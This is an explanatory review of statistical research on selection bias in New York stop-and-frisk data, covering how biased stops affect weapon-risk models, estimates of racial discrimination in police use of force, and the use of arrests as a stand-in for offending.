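The real stop records contain a pattern that bias reversal would explain. Goel and colleagues' model predicted a lower chance of finding a weapon on Black people than on white people stopped in the same recorded circumstances. If officers stopped Black people on weaker evidence, this difference would appear even when similar people of both races were equally likely to be armed. A real difference in risk could also produce it.

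### Why both results can be true

The two papers differ in three respects:

| | Kallus and Zhou | Rambachan and Roth |
|---|---|---|
| What determines whose outcome is known | Recorded facts only | Unrecorded clues as well |
| Fairness adjustment | Separate thresholds to equalise errors | None |
| Comparison | Innocent people of different races in the city | One group's predictions under more and less biased officers |

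The most important difference is between comparing two models and comparing two racial groups. Suppose a model trained on unbiased searches would target 30% of innocent Black people for a search, while one trained on biased searches would target 25%. Both would target 15% of innocent white people. The officers' bias has made the model more favourable to Black people, as Rambachan and Roth predict, but innocent Black people are still much more likely to be targeted than innocent white people. Rambachan and Roth say explicitly that they don't claim such a model is fair.

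The fairness adjustment can also cancel the reversal. If bias in past searches lowers every Black person's score by the same amount, the order of scores among Black people doesn't change. Kallus and Zhou's method sets the threshold for Black people from their own scores, so it would target the same people as it would without that bias. The difference between the people in the records and the people in the city would remain.

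Officers making street stops probably use clues that the form's tick-boxes don't record. Gaebler and Goel trained a model on 33 facts that officers knew before deciding whether to frisk, and it ranked an armed person above an unarmed one 79% of the time. Some of its errors may reflect clues that officers noticed but didn't record, though others may reflect facts that officers couldn't see either.

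Rambachan and Roth's model is less convincing where it assumes that officers judge risk fairly well and simply apply a lower threshold to Black people. Goel and colleagues rated many weapon stops as very unlikely to find a weapon, which suggests that officers often judged risk poorly or stopped people for other reasons. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that their conclusions might change if discrimination came from stereotypes, or if officers' judgements were less reliable for one group.

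Both kinds of selection probably affect New York's records. Commanders decide how many officers to send to each precinct, and the records reflect that decision. Officers then choose whom to stop, partly from clues that the records omit. Reweighting by precinct and race can correct only for the first decision. Kallus and Zhou's study is therefore good evidence that equal error rates among stopped people may not carry over to another population, but weaker evidence about how large the gaps in error rates would be among people on the street.

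### When the model does not receive race

New York officers are not allowed to use race as a general predictor, so a model built for them would probably leave it out. This would also rule out Kallus and Zhou's adjustment, which chooses a threshold based on each person's race.

A model that isn't given race makes the same prediction for two people with the same recorded facts. In the invented example, suppose there are 100 people of each race. Officers search 50 white people with an average risk of 15% and 75 Black people with an average risk of 12.5%. The model would predict the combined average, 13.5%, for everyone. If the officers were unbiased, it would predict 15%, so their bias against Black people lowers the predictions for white people as well.

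When race is left out of the model, the effect on the gap between groups depends on the other features. Rambachan and Roth imagine a single feature that nearly all white people and very few Black people have. If the extra Black people whom biased officers search have the feature, the model lowers its prediction for a group that is mostly white. If they lack it, the lower predictions go mainly to Black people. When the features completely reveal a person's race, leaving race out changes nothing and the reversal remains. In New York, precinct partly reveals race, so some of the reversal might survive there. The usual worry about proxies is the opposite, that they let a model discriminate after its developer has removed race.

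Evidence from New York's bail courts suggests that a model trained on biased stops will often repeat the bias. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) found that two algorithms discriminated against Black defendants even though neither received race or ethnicity as an input. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) compared white and Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested if released. A model trained in the ordinary way on released defendants gave the Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (about 8%) higher.

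They traced this gap to the model's inputs. In a model that adds up weighted features, the gap is:

Δ = Σ_k Γ_k β_k

Here β_k is the weight on feature k, and Γ_k is the racial difference in that feature among people with the same true outcome. If Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a past felony conviction than white defendants who would behave the same way, and the model adds 8 points of risk for a conviction, this feature contributes 0.8 points to the gap. The "high crime area" box could have a similar effect in stop records, since officers tick it more often in neighbourhoods with more Black residents.

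Correcting for the missing outcomes of detained defendants reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs removed the gap, and this worked almost as well when the researchers used only released defendants without correcting for selection. This result is more encouraging than Kallus and Zhou's. One reason may be that judges released 72% of defendants, so the data covered most of the people the model was for, whereas police stop only a tiny share of the people they see. The bail study also counted a rearrest as misconduct, which is a separate problem if police arrest some groups more readily.

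### Correcting for unrecorded clues

Arnold and colleagues could correct for selection because New York assigns bail judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers plotted the rate of misconduct among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released everyone. They didn't have to extend it far, because many judges released a high share of defendants, and some released 85% or more.

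This would be much harder with stops. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety*, which proposes a way to learn weights for New York's records, notes that the public files don't identify officers. Even if they did, analysts wouldn't find an officer who stops nearly everyone who walks past. The method might work better for frisks, since officers frisk about half of the people they stop, but an analyst would need to find officers who had encountered similar people for reasons unrelated to their own habits.

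Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out when differences between decision-makers are enough to recover the true risk exactly. With two officers, their formula becomes:

true risk = (difference in weapons found per person encountered) / (difference in search rates)

The formula works only if the unrecorded clues that make one officer more likely than another to search someone are not systematically related to whether that person is armed. This condition fails in Rambachan and Roth's setting. Suppose two officers meet the same invented pedestrians, and one searches everyone whose risk of carrying a weapon is above 5%, while the other searches everyone above 10%. They search 75% and 50% of the pedestrians and find weapons on 9.4% and 7.5% of everyone they meet. The formula estimates the average risk at 7.5% instead of the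 true 10%, because it measures risk only among people whom one officer would search and the other wouldn't. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many applications and derive a range for the true risk when it fails.

The range can be wide. The officer who searches 75% of the pedestrians finds weapons on 9.4% of the whole group. The other 25% could in principle all be unarmed or all be armed, so without further assumptions, the true share of pedestrians carrying weapons is between 9.4% and 34.4%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends using knowledge of the field to limit how much people with and without recorded outcomes can be assumed to differ, which narrows the range, and then reporting the whole range instead of a single figure.

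Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, build a similar limit into training. Ordinary reweighting gives more weight to people who resemble those without an outcome, but it fails when decision-makers used unrecorded information. Their method considers every set of weights compatible with the data and with an assumed limit on hidden influence, then trains for the worst one. They tested it on partly simulated data, where they could control the hidden influence. By their measure, the gap between predicted risks and observed rates was up to 28.9% smaller than with traditional methods, and up to 9.8% smaller than with the best existing method. The method also assumes that everyone had some chance of each decision. Officers who never searched anyone below a fixed threshold would violate that assumption, and reweighting can't make up for a type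 of person who was never searched.

Sometimes an analyst can improve a model without knowing the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) studied the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy for two groups and its fairness, measured by how close the groups' selection rates are. They developed a test of whether an existing algorithm could achieve the best possible trade-off under at least some values of the missing outcomes. If it couldn't, they showed how to construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those outcomes are. If the test doesn't rule out the existing algorithm, the data may not show whether a better one exists. They haven't yet applied the method to real records.

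### When the model chooses whom to stop

So far, officers have decided whose outcomes enter the training data. If a police department began stopping people based on a model's scores, the model would influence its own future training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this cycle, in which a decision-maker observes an outcome only when the current model's score is above a threshold, then updates the model with those outcomes.

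Retraining a model on the stops it guides corrects some errors and preserves others. If the model overestimates the risk for people with a certain combination of features, officers will stop them and find few weapons, which is evidence that the score is too high. If it underestimates the risk for another combination, officers will leave those people alone, and the error can persist indefinitely. Bias reversal could become entrenched in the same way, because officers would make few stops in a group with artificially low scores and so record few new outcomes.

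Valdrighi and colleagues discuss earlier research by Kilbertus and colleagues, which found that decision-makers need to make some choices at random to avoid making such bias worse. A bank can do this by approving a few loans its model would reject and seeing who repays, but an officer can't lawfully stop people at random, because every stop requires reasonable suspicion of the person stopped.

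## What can be concluded about discrimination when people who were not stopped are missing?

Stop records show how officers treated the people they stopped, but not how many similar people they let pass. Any conclusion about discrimination therefore needs an assumption about the missing people. In New York's records for 2003 to 2013, a comparison of stopped people alone suggests that about 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic people happened because of race. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, put the figure at 39% after allowing for discrimination in the stops. Other researchers have since found much larger disparities using outside data on whom officers meet. But the evidence for discrimination in the use of force weakens quickly if officers on similar patrols differ even modestly in whom they meet.

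### Why stopped people aren't comparable

In an invented example, officers see 200 white people and 200 Black people. Half of each group are doing something serious, such as fighting, and half are doing something minor, such as jaywalking. Officers stop everyone for serious conduct, but they stop only Black people for minor conduct.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped for serious conduct | 100 | 100 |
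| Force used | 40 (40%) | 50 (50%) |
| Stopped for minor conduct | 0 | 100 |
| Force used | – | 10 (10%) |
| All stops | 100 | 200 |
| Force used | 40 (40%) | 60 (30%) |

Officers use more force on Black people than on white people for the same serious conduct, but force is less common in stops of Black people overall because half of those stops are for jaywalking. An analyst who had only the overall rates would conclude that officers treat white people more harshly.

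Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, because the analyst has selected cases based on something race had already affected. The stop is a collider, meaning that race and conduct both affect it, so the two become correlated among stopped people even though they are unrelated among the people officers see. Controlling for more facts about the stop helps only if those facts capture whatever led the officer both to make the stop and to use force. An officer's mood or sense of threat could influence both decisions, but the stop form has no field for either.

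### Knox and colleagues' correction

Knox and colleagues take as their unit the encounter, meaning any occasion on which an officer sees a civilian. They ask what would have happened if a comparable white person had been there instead. Their answer depends on four assumptions:

- Officers use force only during stops, and the records include all of those stops.
- Officers never stop a white person whom they would have let pass if that person had been Black or Hispanic.
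- Force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make whatever the person's race as in stops they make only because the person is Black or Hispanic.
- After the analyst accounts for recorded facts such as precinct and time, officers meet people of different races in similar circumstances.

Let b and w be the shares of stopped Black and white people on whom officers used force. Let ρ be the share of stops of Black people that officers would not have made if the person had been white. The average effect of race on the Black people stopped is then:

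effect = b − (1 − ρ) · w

In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the effect is 30% − 0.5 × 40%, or 10 percentage points. If the 200 Black people stopped had been white, officers would have used force on 40 of them instead of 60. Comparing stopped people directly gives −10 points.

For everyone stopped, including white people, the method gives only a range. The analyst would need to know how often officers would have used force on the 100 white people if they had been Black. This is the rate for Black people stopped for serious conduct, but the records mix these stops with the others. By the third assumption, the rate is at least the overall 30%. It can't exceed 60%, the rate if all 60 uses of force happened in the 100 serious stops. The average effect for all 300 people is therefore between 3.3 and 13.3 points, and the true value in the example is 10.

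The records don't determine ρ, because any value from zero to just below one fits them. Knox and colleagues instead derived values from two earlier studies. They calculated that Gelman and colleagues' comparison of stops with past arrests implies a ρ of 0.32 for Black people. In Goel and colleagues' study, 3.8% of stops of similar white people and 2.5% of stops of Black people found a weapon, which implies a ρ of at least 0.34. To see why, suppose that the stops officers would make regardless of race find a weapon 3.8% of the time. Even if the additional stops made because of race found no weapons, they would have to make up 34% of all stops of Black people to bring the average down to 2.5%.

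Knox and colleagues find the agreement between the two figures somewhat reassuring, but both figures are uncertain. Ridgeway's later version of the arrest comparison would imply a ρ near zero, and biased arrests could have distorted both versions. The hit-rate calculation covers only weapon stops and needs the fourth assumption to rule out infra-marginality.

### What changed in the New York estimates

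In a 2019 study of police use of force, the economist Roland Fryer used about five million New York stops to compare stopped people of different races, controlling for the circumstances. According to Knox and colleagues, he reported bias in the use of lower-level force but none in lethal encounters. They reran his analysis of lower-level force with ρ set to 0.32. The table gives the estimated number of extra uses of force per 1,000 stops when the person is Black or Hispanic instead of white, after adjusting for recorded circumstances.

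| Force of at least this severity | Stopped people only | Corrected range |
|---|---|---|
| Hands, Black people | 23.5 | 87.0 to 96.7 |
| Handcuffs, Black people | 4.0 | 16.6 to 19.1 |
| Hands, Hispanic people | 15.4 | 78.9 to 88.3 |
| Push to a wall, Hispanic people | 2.4 | 22.2 to 25.8 |
| Drawn weapon, Hispanic people | −0.1 | 3.1 to 3.7 |

Officers used force on Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times in these years. The uncorrected method attributes about 75,000 of these cases to race, and the corrected one about 307,000. The ranges in the table look precise only because Knox and colleagues fixed ρ. If ρ were zero, the ranges would shrink to the uncorrected figures.

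Knox and colleagues also found an error in how Fryer handled severe force. When he studied force above a certain level, he dropped every stop with a lower level of force instead of counting it as a stop without severe force. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8% of uses of force from the analysis. The mistake doesn't affect the 10% and 39% figures, which cover force of any kind.

The corrected estimates also measure something broader, because they include all the force used in stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white, even if officers treat everyone alike once a stop has begun. Suppose officers use force in 20% of all stops, whatever the person's race or conduct, and 32% of the Black people they stop would not have been stopped if they had been white (ρ = 0.32). The uncorrected gap is zero, which correctly describes behaviour after the stop. The corrected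 effect is 6.4 percentage points, which is also correct because it includes the force used in those additional stops. The rise from 10% to 39% therefore doesn't by itself show that Fryer underestimated bias in what officers did after making a stop.

### Can an effect among stopped people still be well defined?

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) defend the narrower question in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an officer's report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. Changing "Black" to "white" in the report would change the prosecutor's belief about the person's race without undoing the arrest. An analyst can therefore ask whether the prosecutor discriminates among people already arrested, even if the police discriminated in arresting them.

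To estimate this effect, the analyst compares people with the same recorded facts x and averages the differences:

effect = Σ_x (charge rate for Black people with x − charge rate for white people with x) · share of arrested people with x

Estimating discrimination in charging decisions from data on arrested people alone requires a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded facts, those the prosecutor sees as Black and those the prosecutor sees as white must be equally likely to face charges if the prosecutor saw them all as the same race. The condition would fail if prosecutors read witness statements that the analyst didn't have, and such statements were more common in white people's cases. The method also needs overlap, which means that each set of recorded facts must occur among both Black and white people.

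In the jaywalking example, the analyst could find the correct gap of 10 points by comparing stops for serious conduct across races, if the form recorded conduct. But no white person was stopped for minor conduct, so overlap fails for those stops, and the records contain no evidence of how officers would treat a white jaywalker after a stop.

Police use of force is a harder case than charging because the same officer usually decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that an officer's impression of race could sometimes change between the two decisions, for instance when a driver whose skin tone the officer had glimpsed hands over a licence with an unexpected name. But they accept that it is often hard to imagine changing race partway through one officer's decisions, and they name use of force as a difficult case.

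Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, replied that subset ignorability is implausible for force. If officers discriminate in stops, and their unrecorded suspicion affects both whom they stop and whether they use force, the condition holds only when different biases cancel out exactly. If officers never stop anyone just for being white, the condition would require them to be as violent towards jaywalkers as towards people committing assault. This objection is strong against studies of force based on stop forms but much weaker against the prosecutor example, because an analyst with the full case file may have nearly everything the prosecutor saw.

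The direction of the bias is less certain than Knox and colleagues' first paper suggests. An online note, *bias both ways*, shows that a comparison of stopped people can also overstate discrimination. In its example, half of encounters involve diligent officers and half involve lazy, violent ones:

| | Diligent officers | Lazy officers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a stop, white and Black | 50% and 60% | 10% and 20% |
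| Chance of force once stopped, white and Black | 10% and 20% | 10% and 90% |

Lazy officers make a quarter of the stops of Black people but only a sixth of the stops of white people. The uncorrected gap in force is 27.5 points. The true effect of race on force among everyone stopped is 25 points if race can affect only what happens after the stop, and 26 if it can also affect whether the stop happens. The example violates Knox and colleagues' third assumption, because violent officers make half of the additional stops of Black people.

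This objection affects the ranges in the table above but not the estimate of 39%. The formula for Black people who were stopped, b − (1 − ρ)w, doesn't need the third assumption. In the note's example, where ρ is 0.25, the formula gives 30 points. This is the correct effect for that group, and it is larger than the uncorrected gap.

### A risk ratio based on outside surveys

If analysts knew whom officers encountered, they wouldn't have to guess ρ. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, estimate how many times more likely an encounter is to end in force if the civilian is Black instead of white:

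risk ratio = (b / w) · (odds that a stop is of a Black person) / (odds that an encounter is with a Black person)

The first factor compares force among stopped people. The rest, which Zhao and colleagues call the bias factor, measures how overrepresented Black people are among stops. In the jaywalking example, the first factor, b/w, is 0.75. Black people outnumber white people two to one among stops but are equally common among encounters, so the bias factor is 2 and the risk ratio is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. This matches the true ratio, since officers used force on 60 of 200 Black people and 40 of 200 white people. The method doesn't require Knox and colleagues' second and third assumptions or the total number of encounters.

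Zhao and colleagues' estimate requires the racial mix of police encounters, which nobody records, so they substituted data from two surveys. They used Current Population Survey data on residents of the part of the New York metropolitan area that is in New York State, and the Police-Public Contact Survey, which asks people across the country about their contact with police.

| Source for the mix of encounters | Risk ratio, Black to white | 95% confidence interval |
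|---|---|---|
| None (stopped people only) | 1.29 | 1.28 to 1.30 |
| Population survey, New York area | 13.6 | 12.8 to 14.3 |
| Contact survey, large metropolitan areas | 16.7 | 15.4 to 18.4 |
| The same, weighted by number of contacts | 19.9 | 14.2 to 29.0 |
| Contact survey, people stopped in public | 29.2 | 23.5 to 36.5 |
| Contact survey, all respondents | 32.3 | 31.3 to 33.3 |

The choice of survey changes the estimated ratio far more than the confidence intervals suggest. New York officers stopped about five Black people for every white person. The ratio of 32.3 therefore implies that they met about five white people for every Black person. That may be reasonable for the country but not for New York. The ratio of 13.6 implies that they met about two white people for every Black person. Black people made up 36.7% of the city's Black and white residents in 2010, which would give a ratio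 of about 12.

Even 12 is far above what Knox and colleagues' figures imply. Under their assumptions, the bias factor equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of 0.32 gives a factor of about 1.5 and a risk ratio of about 1.9. A risk ratio of 13.6 would require a ρ of about 0.9, meaning that nine in ten stops of Black people would not have happened if the person had been white. The gap comes mainly from the benchmark. Gelman and colleagues' arrest benchmark allows for some differences in crime between groups and places, while Zhao and colleagues compare citywide stops with population and attribute the whole difference to race. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out visible behaviour may have inflated the effect, but think it highly implausible that this explains all of it.

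They also treat unreported stops as a minor concern because New York officers must report every stop. The court monitor found that officers failed to report about 18% of stops in 2025, which makes that requirement less reassuring, although the figure comes from a later period. The bias would depend on whether officers fail to report stops of one group, or stops involving force, more often than others.

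### Who was present in the precinct?

Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation for each precinct using census counts of residents. In several precincts, the estimated risk of force was more than 30 times higher for Black people than for white people. Many of the highest ratios were in wealthy parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, while two precincts where Black people made up over 90% of the Black and white residents combined had unusually low ratios. In such places, resident counts poorly reflect whom officers meet. The census counted 25 residents in the Central Park precinct, where most of the people officers see must live elsewhere. When Zhao and colleagues assumed that one encounter in ten involved someone from the wider city, the precinct estimates moved closer together.

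Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, replaced this guess with anonymous mobile-phone data. The data show how much time people living in one precinct spend in each of the others. Huang and colleagues describe the result as an average of residents' racial mix, weighted by the time they spend in the precinct. (Their printed formula divides by the total time of each home precinct's residents, which would instead average over the places that those residents visit.)

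An invented example shows how much the choice of benchmark can change the bias factor. In one precinct, 5% of residents are Black, but visitors from areas that are 50% Black account for 30% of the time people spend there, so 18.5% of the people present are Black. If 60% of stops are of Black people, the bias factor is 28.5 with residents as the benchmark and 6.6 with people present. In another precinct, 90% of residents and 90% of people stopped are Black, so the resident benchmark gives a factor of 1. With the same share of visitors, also from areas that are 50% Black, 78% of the people present are Black, and the factor rises to about 2.5.

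The New York results changed in a similar way. With residents as the benchmark, discrimination seemed much weaker in precincts with more Black residents. That pattern largely disappeared with the phone data, although the risk ratio still seemed lower where more than 75% of residents were Black. Most precincts still had ratios well above those for stopped people alone, so movement between precincts affects where the disparity seems largest but doesn't fully account for it.

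Huang and colleagues also asked whether the same Black person's risk of experiencing police force would vary by neighbourhood. They estimated that Black people were 1.38 times as likely to experience force in a precinct with 20% Black residents as in one with 80%. Among only those who were stopped, the pattern was reversed. They conclude that officers treat Black people differently in whiter areas mainly when deciding whom to stop, and less when deciding whether to use force.

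The phone data come from 2019, but the stops took place between 2003 and 2013. Huang and colleagues found similar main commuting patterns in census data for 2003 and 2019. The method also applies one travel pattern to everyone living in a precinct, so the estimated mix will be wrong if Black and white residents of the same precinct spend their days in different places. The estimate also covers everyone present, whether or not they do something that might lead to a stop.

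### A sensitivity analysis in two steps

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden variable would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Knox and colleagues' calculation is a sensitivity analysis because it shows how the estimate changes with ρ, but it still assumes that all officers in the same recorded circumstances are equally likely to meet a Black or Hispanic person. Leavitt and colleagues relax both assumptions in turn.

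One study examined New York stops of males aged 17 to 26 from 2003 to 2013, excluding stops that followed a radio call. It grouped stops that matched on precinct, year, season, patrol shift and other facts, including the smaller patrol area where the form gave it, and kept only groups with at least one white person and at least one Black or Hispanic person. Within these groups, officers used force on Black and Hispanic people 2.3 percentage points more often than on white people.

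The first step adds the missing white people. If officers would have stopped them only had they been Black or Hispanic, they have no stop record, and their outcome must be "no force". The analyst therefore needs to choose only how many to add. Suppose a group contains one stop of a Black person and one of a white person, both with force, so the gap is zero. Adding two white people whom officers let pass lowers the white rate from 1 to 1/3, and the gap becomes 2/3. If n is the number of recorded stops and m is the number of people added, then:

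minimum share of encounters in which officers would stop only a Black or Hispanic person = m / (n + m)

In this group, the minimum is 2/4, or 50%.

The second step lets officers differ in whom they meet. For any two encounters in the same group, the odds that the civilian is Black or Hispanic can differ by up to a factor Γ. When Γ is 1, the odds are equal. When Γ is larger, the analysis assumes whichever odds within that limit are least favourable to a finding of discrimination.

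Differences in whom officers encounter can create a racial gap in the use of force without any discrimination. In an invented example, two officers patrol the same area and have 100 encounters each, all of which become stops. The first uses force in 30% of stops and the second in 10%, whatever the person's race. The first officer prefers a block where 58% of encounters are with Black or Hispanic people, compared with 50% for the second, which corresponds to a Γ of about 1.4. Force then occurs in 20.7% of stops of Black and Hispanic people and 19.1% of stops of white people.

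Leavitt and colleagues found the following thresholds, at which the evidence for discrimination in force stops being statistically significant:

| Assumption about stops | Γ at which significance disappears |
|---|---|
| No discrimination in stops | 1.06 |
| At least 34% of encounters would lead to a stop only for a Black or Hispanic person | 1.33 |
| The same, with Γ limited by local census data | 1.36 to 1.37 |

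Allowing for discrimination in stops makes the finding more robust, but the result is no longer significant above a Γ of 1.33, whatever level of discrimination in stops is assumed. That is still a small difference, equivalent to one encounter having a 50% chance of being with a Black or Hispanic person and another in the same group having a 57% chance.

The last row of the table accounts for officers being able to choose which blocks to patrol but not who lives there. This limit made little difference, because 77% of encounters were in groups whose local areas varied enough in racial mix to produce odds ratios at least as large as the threshold. Such differences were therefore possible, but this doesn't show that they occurred. They would also have to be correlated with officers' readiness to use force, as in the two-officer example. Researchers could test this with location data for individual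 officers and their histories of using force.

Losing statistical significance isn't evidence that officers treated people equally. Beyond the threshold where significance is lost, most of the values that Leavitt and colleagues couldn't rule out still implied more force against Black and Hispanic people. This is partly because they assume that stops of white people may be missing from the data, but stops of Black and Hispanic people are not.

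### Ranges for a predictive model's errors

An auditor who checks a weapon model for racial gaps has the same problem whenever officers' unrecorded suspicion affected whose outcome they recorded. The auditor can report a range, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* recommends, but the width of that range depends heavily on which error rate the auditor is estimating.

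Suppose officers stop 1,000 people from one racial group, frisk 450 and find weapons on 15. A model flags 9 of the 15 armed people and 44 of the 435 unarmed ones. It also flags 55 of the 550 people officers didn't frisk, but nobody knows whether any of those 550 were armed.

| | Frisked people only | No assumption about the others | Others no likelier to be armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unarmed people flagged | 10.1% | 4.7% to 20.2% | 8.4% to 10.2% |
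| Share of armed people flagged (recall) | 60% | 2% to 91% | 27% to 82% |

The last column assumes that unfrisked people carried weapons at no more than the 3.3% rate found among frisked people, which allows at most 18 hidden weapons. This limit is reasonable if officers frisk the people who seem most dangerous. Eighteen people are a small share of the nearly 1,000 who were unarmed, but they could more than double the number of armed people. If a second group had identical records, the true gap between the groups could be at most about 2 points for unarmed people, but as much as 55 points in either direction for recall.

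A fairness audit of frisks could therefore estimate fairly precisely how often a model flags innocent people, but it wouldn't show whether the model misses armed people of one race more often. An auditor couldn't verify equalised odds, which covers both error rates, but could much more easily check equal opportunity for innocent people.

These ranges cover only people officers stopped. To extend them to everyone officers might encounter, the auditor would again need to know who was on the street. Kallus and Zhou used the residents of each precinct as a proxy, so their citywide error rates have the same weakness as Zhao and colleagues' precinct estimates. Phone data could improve the weights for each precinct, but like the census, they don't record suspicious behaviour.

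## What goes wrong when arrests stand in for offending?

Many risk models are trained to predict arrest because nobody has a full record of offending. Their predictions can make heavy policing look like a high crime rate. Adding a person's neighbourhood may make a model better at predicting arrests but worse at identifying people who offend. The share of offences that lead to arrest also varies by place. In Tennessee, about a quarter of recorded simple assaults in Memphis led to an arrest, compared with about half in Nashville. If police use the predictions to direct patrols, the resulting arrests can distort later predictions. Simulations show how this could happen, but no field trial has tested the whole cycle. The best-known trial found no significant change in the racial mix of arrests.

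### How a useful feature can make predictions worse

Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome, such as arrest, differs systematically from the outcome of interest, such as offending. In an invented example, two areas each have 1,000 residents, half of whom offend often and half occasionally. In the heavily policed area, police arrest 60% of the frequent offenders and 20% of the occasional offenders each year. In the lightly policed area, they arrest 30% and 10%.

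| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| People not arrested last year | 600 | 800 |
| Frequent offenders among them | 33% | 44% |
| Their chance of arrest next year | 33% | 19% |
| People arrested last year | 400 | 200 |
| Frequent offenders among them | 75% | 75% |
| Their chance of arrest next year | 50% | 25% |

Police in the heavily policed area would probably have caught a frequent offender within a year, so people with no arrest in the past year are less likely to be frequent offenders there than in the other area. They are still more likely to be arrested next year, because police there arrest so many more people.

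Suppose a court wants to flag the 600 people with the highest predicted risk. A model that uses only last year's arrests would flag everyone police arrested, and 450 of them would be frequent offenders. A model that also uses the area would flag the 400 people arrested in the heavily policed area and 200 of their neighbours who were not arrested. Only about 367 of those 600 would be frequent offenders, because the model would leave out the 200 people arrested in the lightly policed area, three quarters of whom offend often.

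A developer who tested both models on next year's arrests would choose the wrong one, because the model that includes the area would correctly predict 267 arrests and the model without it would correctly predict 250.

Location improved the predictions of weapon finds in New York because if a search turns up a weapon, the person had one, wherever the search took place. But the number of arrests in an area depends on how many officers work there as well as on how much crime there is.

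### A rule for leaving features out

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that a feature is sure to do this kind of harm if, given the other features, its correlations with arrest and with offending have opposite signs. An analyst should leave such a feature out. This version of the rule assumes that the prediction is a linear function of the feature.

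Their proof also shows where the harm comes from. Let Y be offending, X the features already in the model, and Ŷ the prediction of arrest once the analyst adds the new feature. Adding it changes the mean squared error, measured against offending, by:

change in error = E[ Var(Ŷ | X) ] − 2 · E[ Cov(Ŷ, Y | X) ]

The first term measures how far the new feature spreads out the predictions for people who otherwise look alike, and the second, the covariance, measures how well that spread follows their actual offending. If the covariance is zero or negative, any spread adds error. In the two-area example, the covariance is negative among people with no arrest and zero among the rest, so adding the area raises the error from 0.271 to 0.284.

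The formula also implies that a feature can do harm without meeting the rule, since the error still rises if the covariance is positive but less than half the variance. But if arrests differ from offending only by random noise unrelated to the features, extra features generally help, as most developers expect.

In practice, an analyst can calculate the correlation with arrest but has to make an assumption about the correlation with offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show how much depends on this, using 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests. Another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The researchers simulated future offending with this formula:

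P(offends) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ·(heavily policed district)

The model that excluded the district did better when ρ was negative, and the model that included it did better when ρ was clearly positive. A negative ρ means that, of two people with the same age and arrest record, the one from the heavily policed district is less likely to offend. The two-area example shows why this is plausible, but arrest data can't confirm it.

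Their medical example is stronger evidence because it includes a measure of the true outcome. Hospitals use predicted spending to choose patients for extra care, although the choice should depend on how ill patients will be. A 150-feature model of spending found fewer patients with at least three chronic diseases than a 128-feature model that left out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model did better at every programme size and also enrolled more Black patients. The data were a synthetic copy of real patient records, which keeps the relationships between variables but protects patients' privacy.

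### Keeping the feature and modelling the error

Dropping the neighbourhood from the model doesn't remove the bias. In the two-area example, the simpler model gives everyone without an arrest the same score, although 33% of those people in one area and 44% in the other are frequent offenders. An analyst who knew the four arrest rates could use the area to infer offending from arrests more accurately.

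Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, propose a general version of this. Their model treats offending as a hidden quantity u and describes how it produces arrests y in year t:

y_t ~ Normal( αX + γu_t , σ )

The number of arrests in a neighbourhood depends on how much offending happens there, but also on the level of policing and on random variation. Offending itself also varies between neighbourhoods. A model trained on arrests therefore predicts arrests instead of offending.

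In a simulation with the same structure as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues', this method was more accurate than regression with or without the neighbourhood. It was nearly as accurate as a model trained on the true outcomes, and its errors were unrelated to the level of policing. But the researchers had supplied values of β and γ centred on the true ones, which arrest data can't determine. When they supplied wrong values, accuracy fell, and a wrong β also brought back systematic errors between neighbourhoods.

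The method is more practical where outside measurements exist. For diabetes, blood tests suggest that doctors have missed the disease in 29% of uninsured American diabetics and 16% of insured ones. Mikhaeil and colleagues used those figures to correct a model trained on diagnoses, and its predicted risks closely matched the true rates in both groups. They doubt that anyone could do the same for crime, because the true rate can't be measured. An analyst can still vary β and γ over a plausible range and report how much the predictions change. Leaving the neighbourhood out of the model also relies on a guess about β, though a less visible one.

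### How often does a violent crime lead to an arrest?

Some researchers regard arrests for violent crime as a fairly unbiased measure of offending, because officers have less discretion than they do with drugs or traffic offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tests this view with nearly 3.5 million violent crimes that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each crime had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The records include offences whether or not they led to an arrest.

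| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
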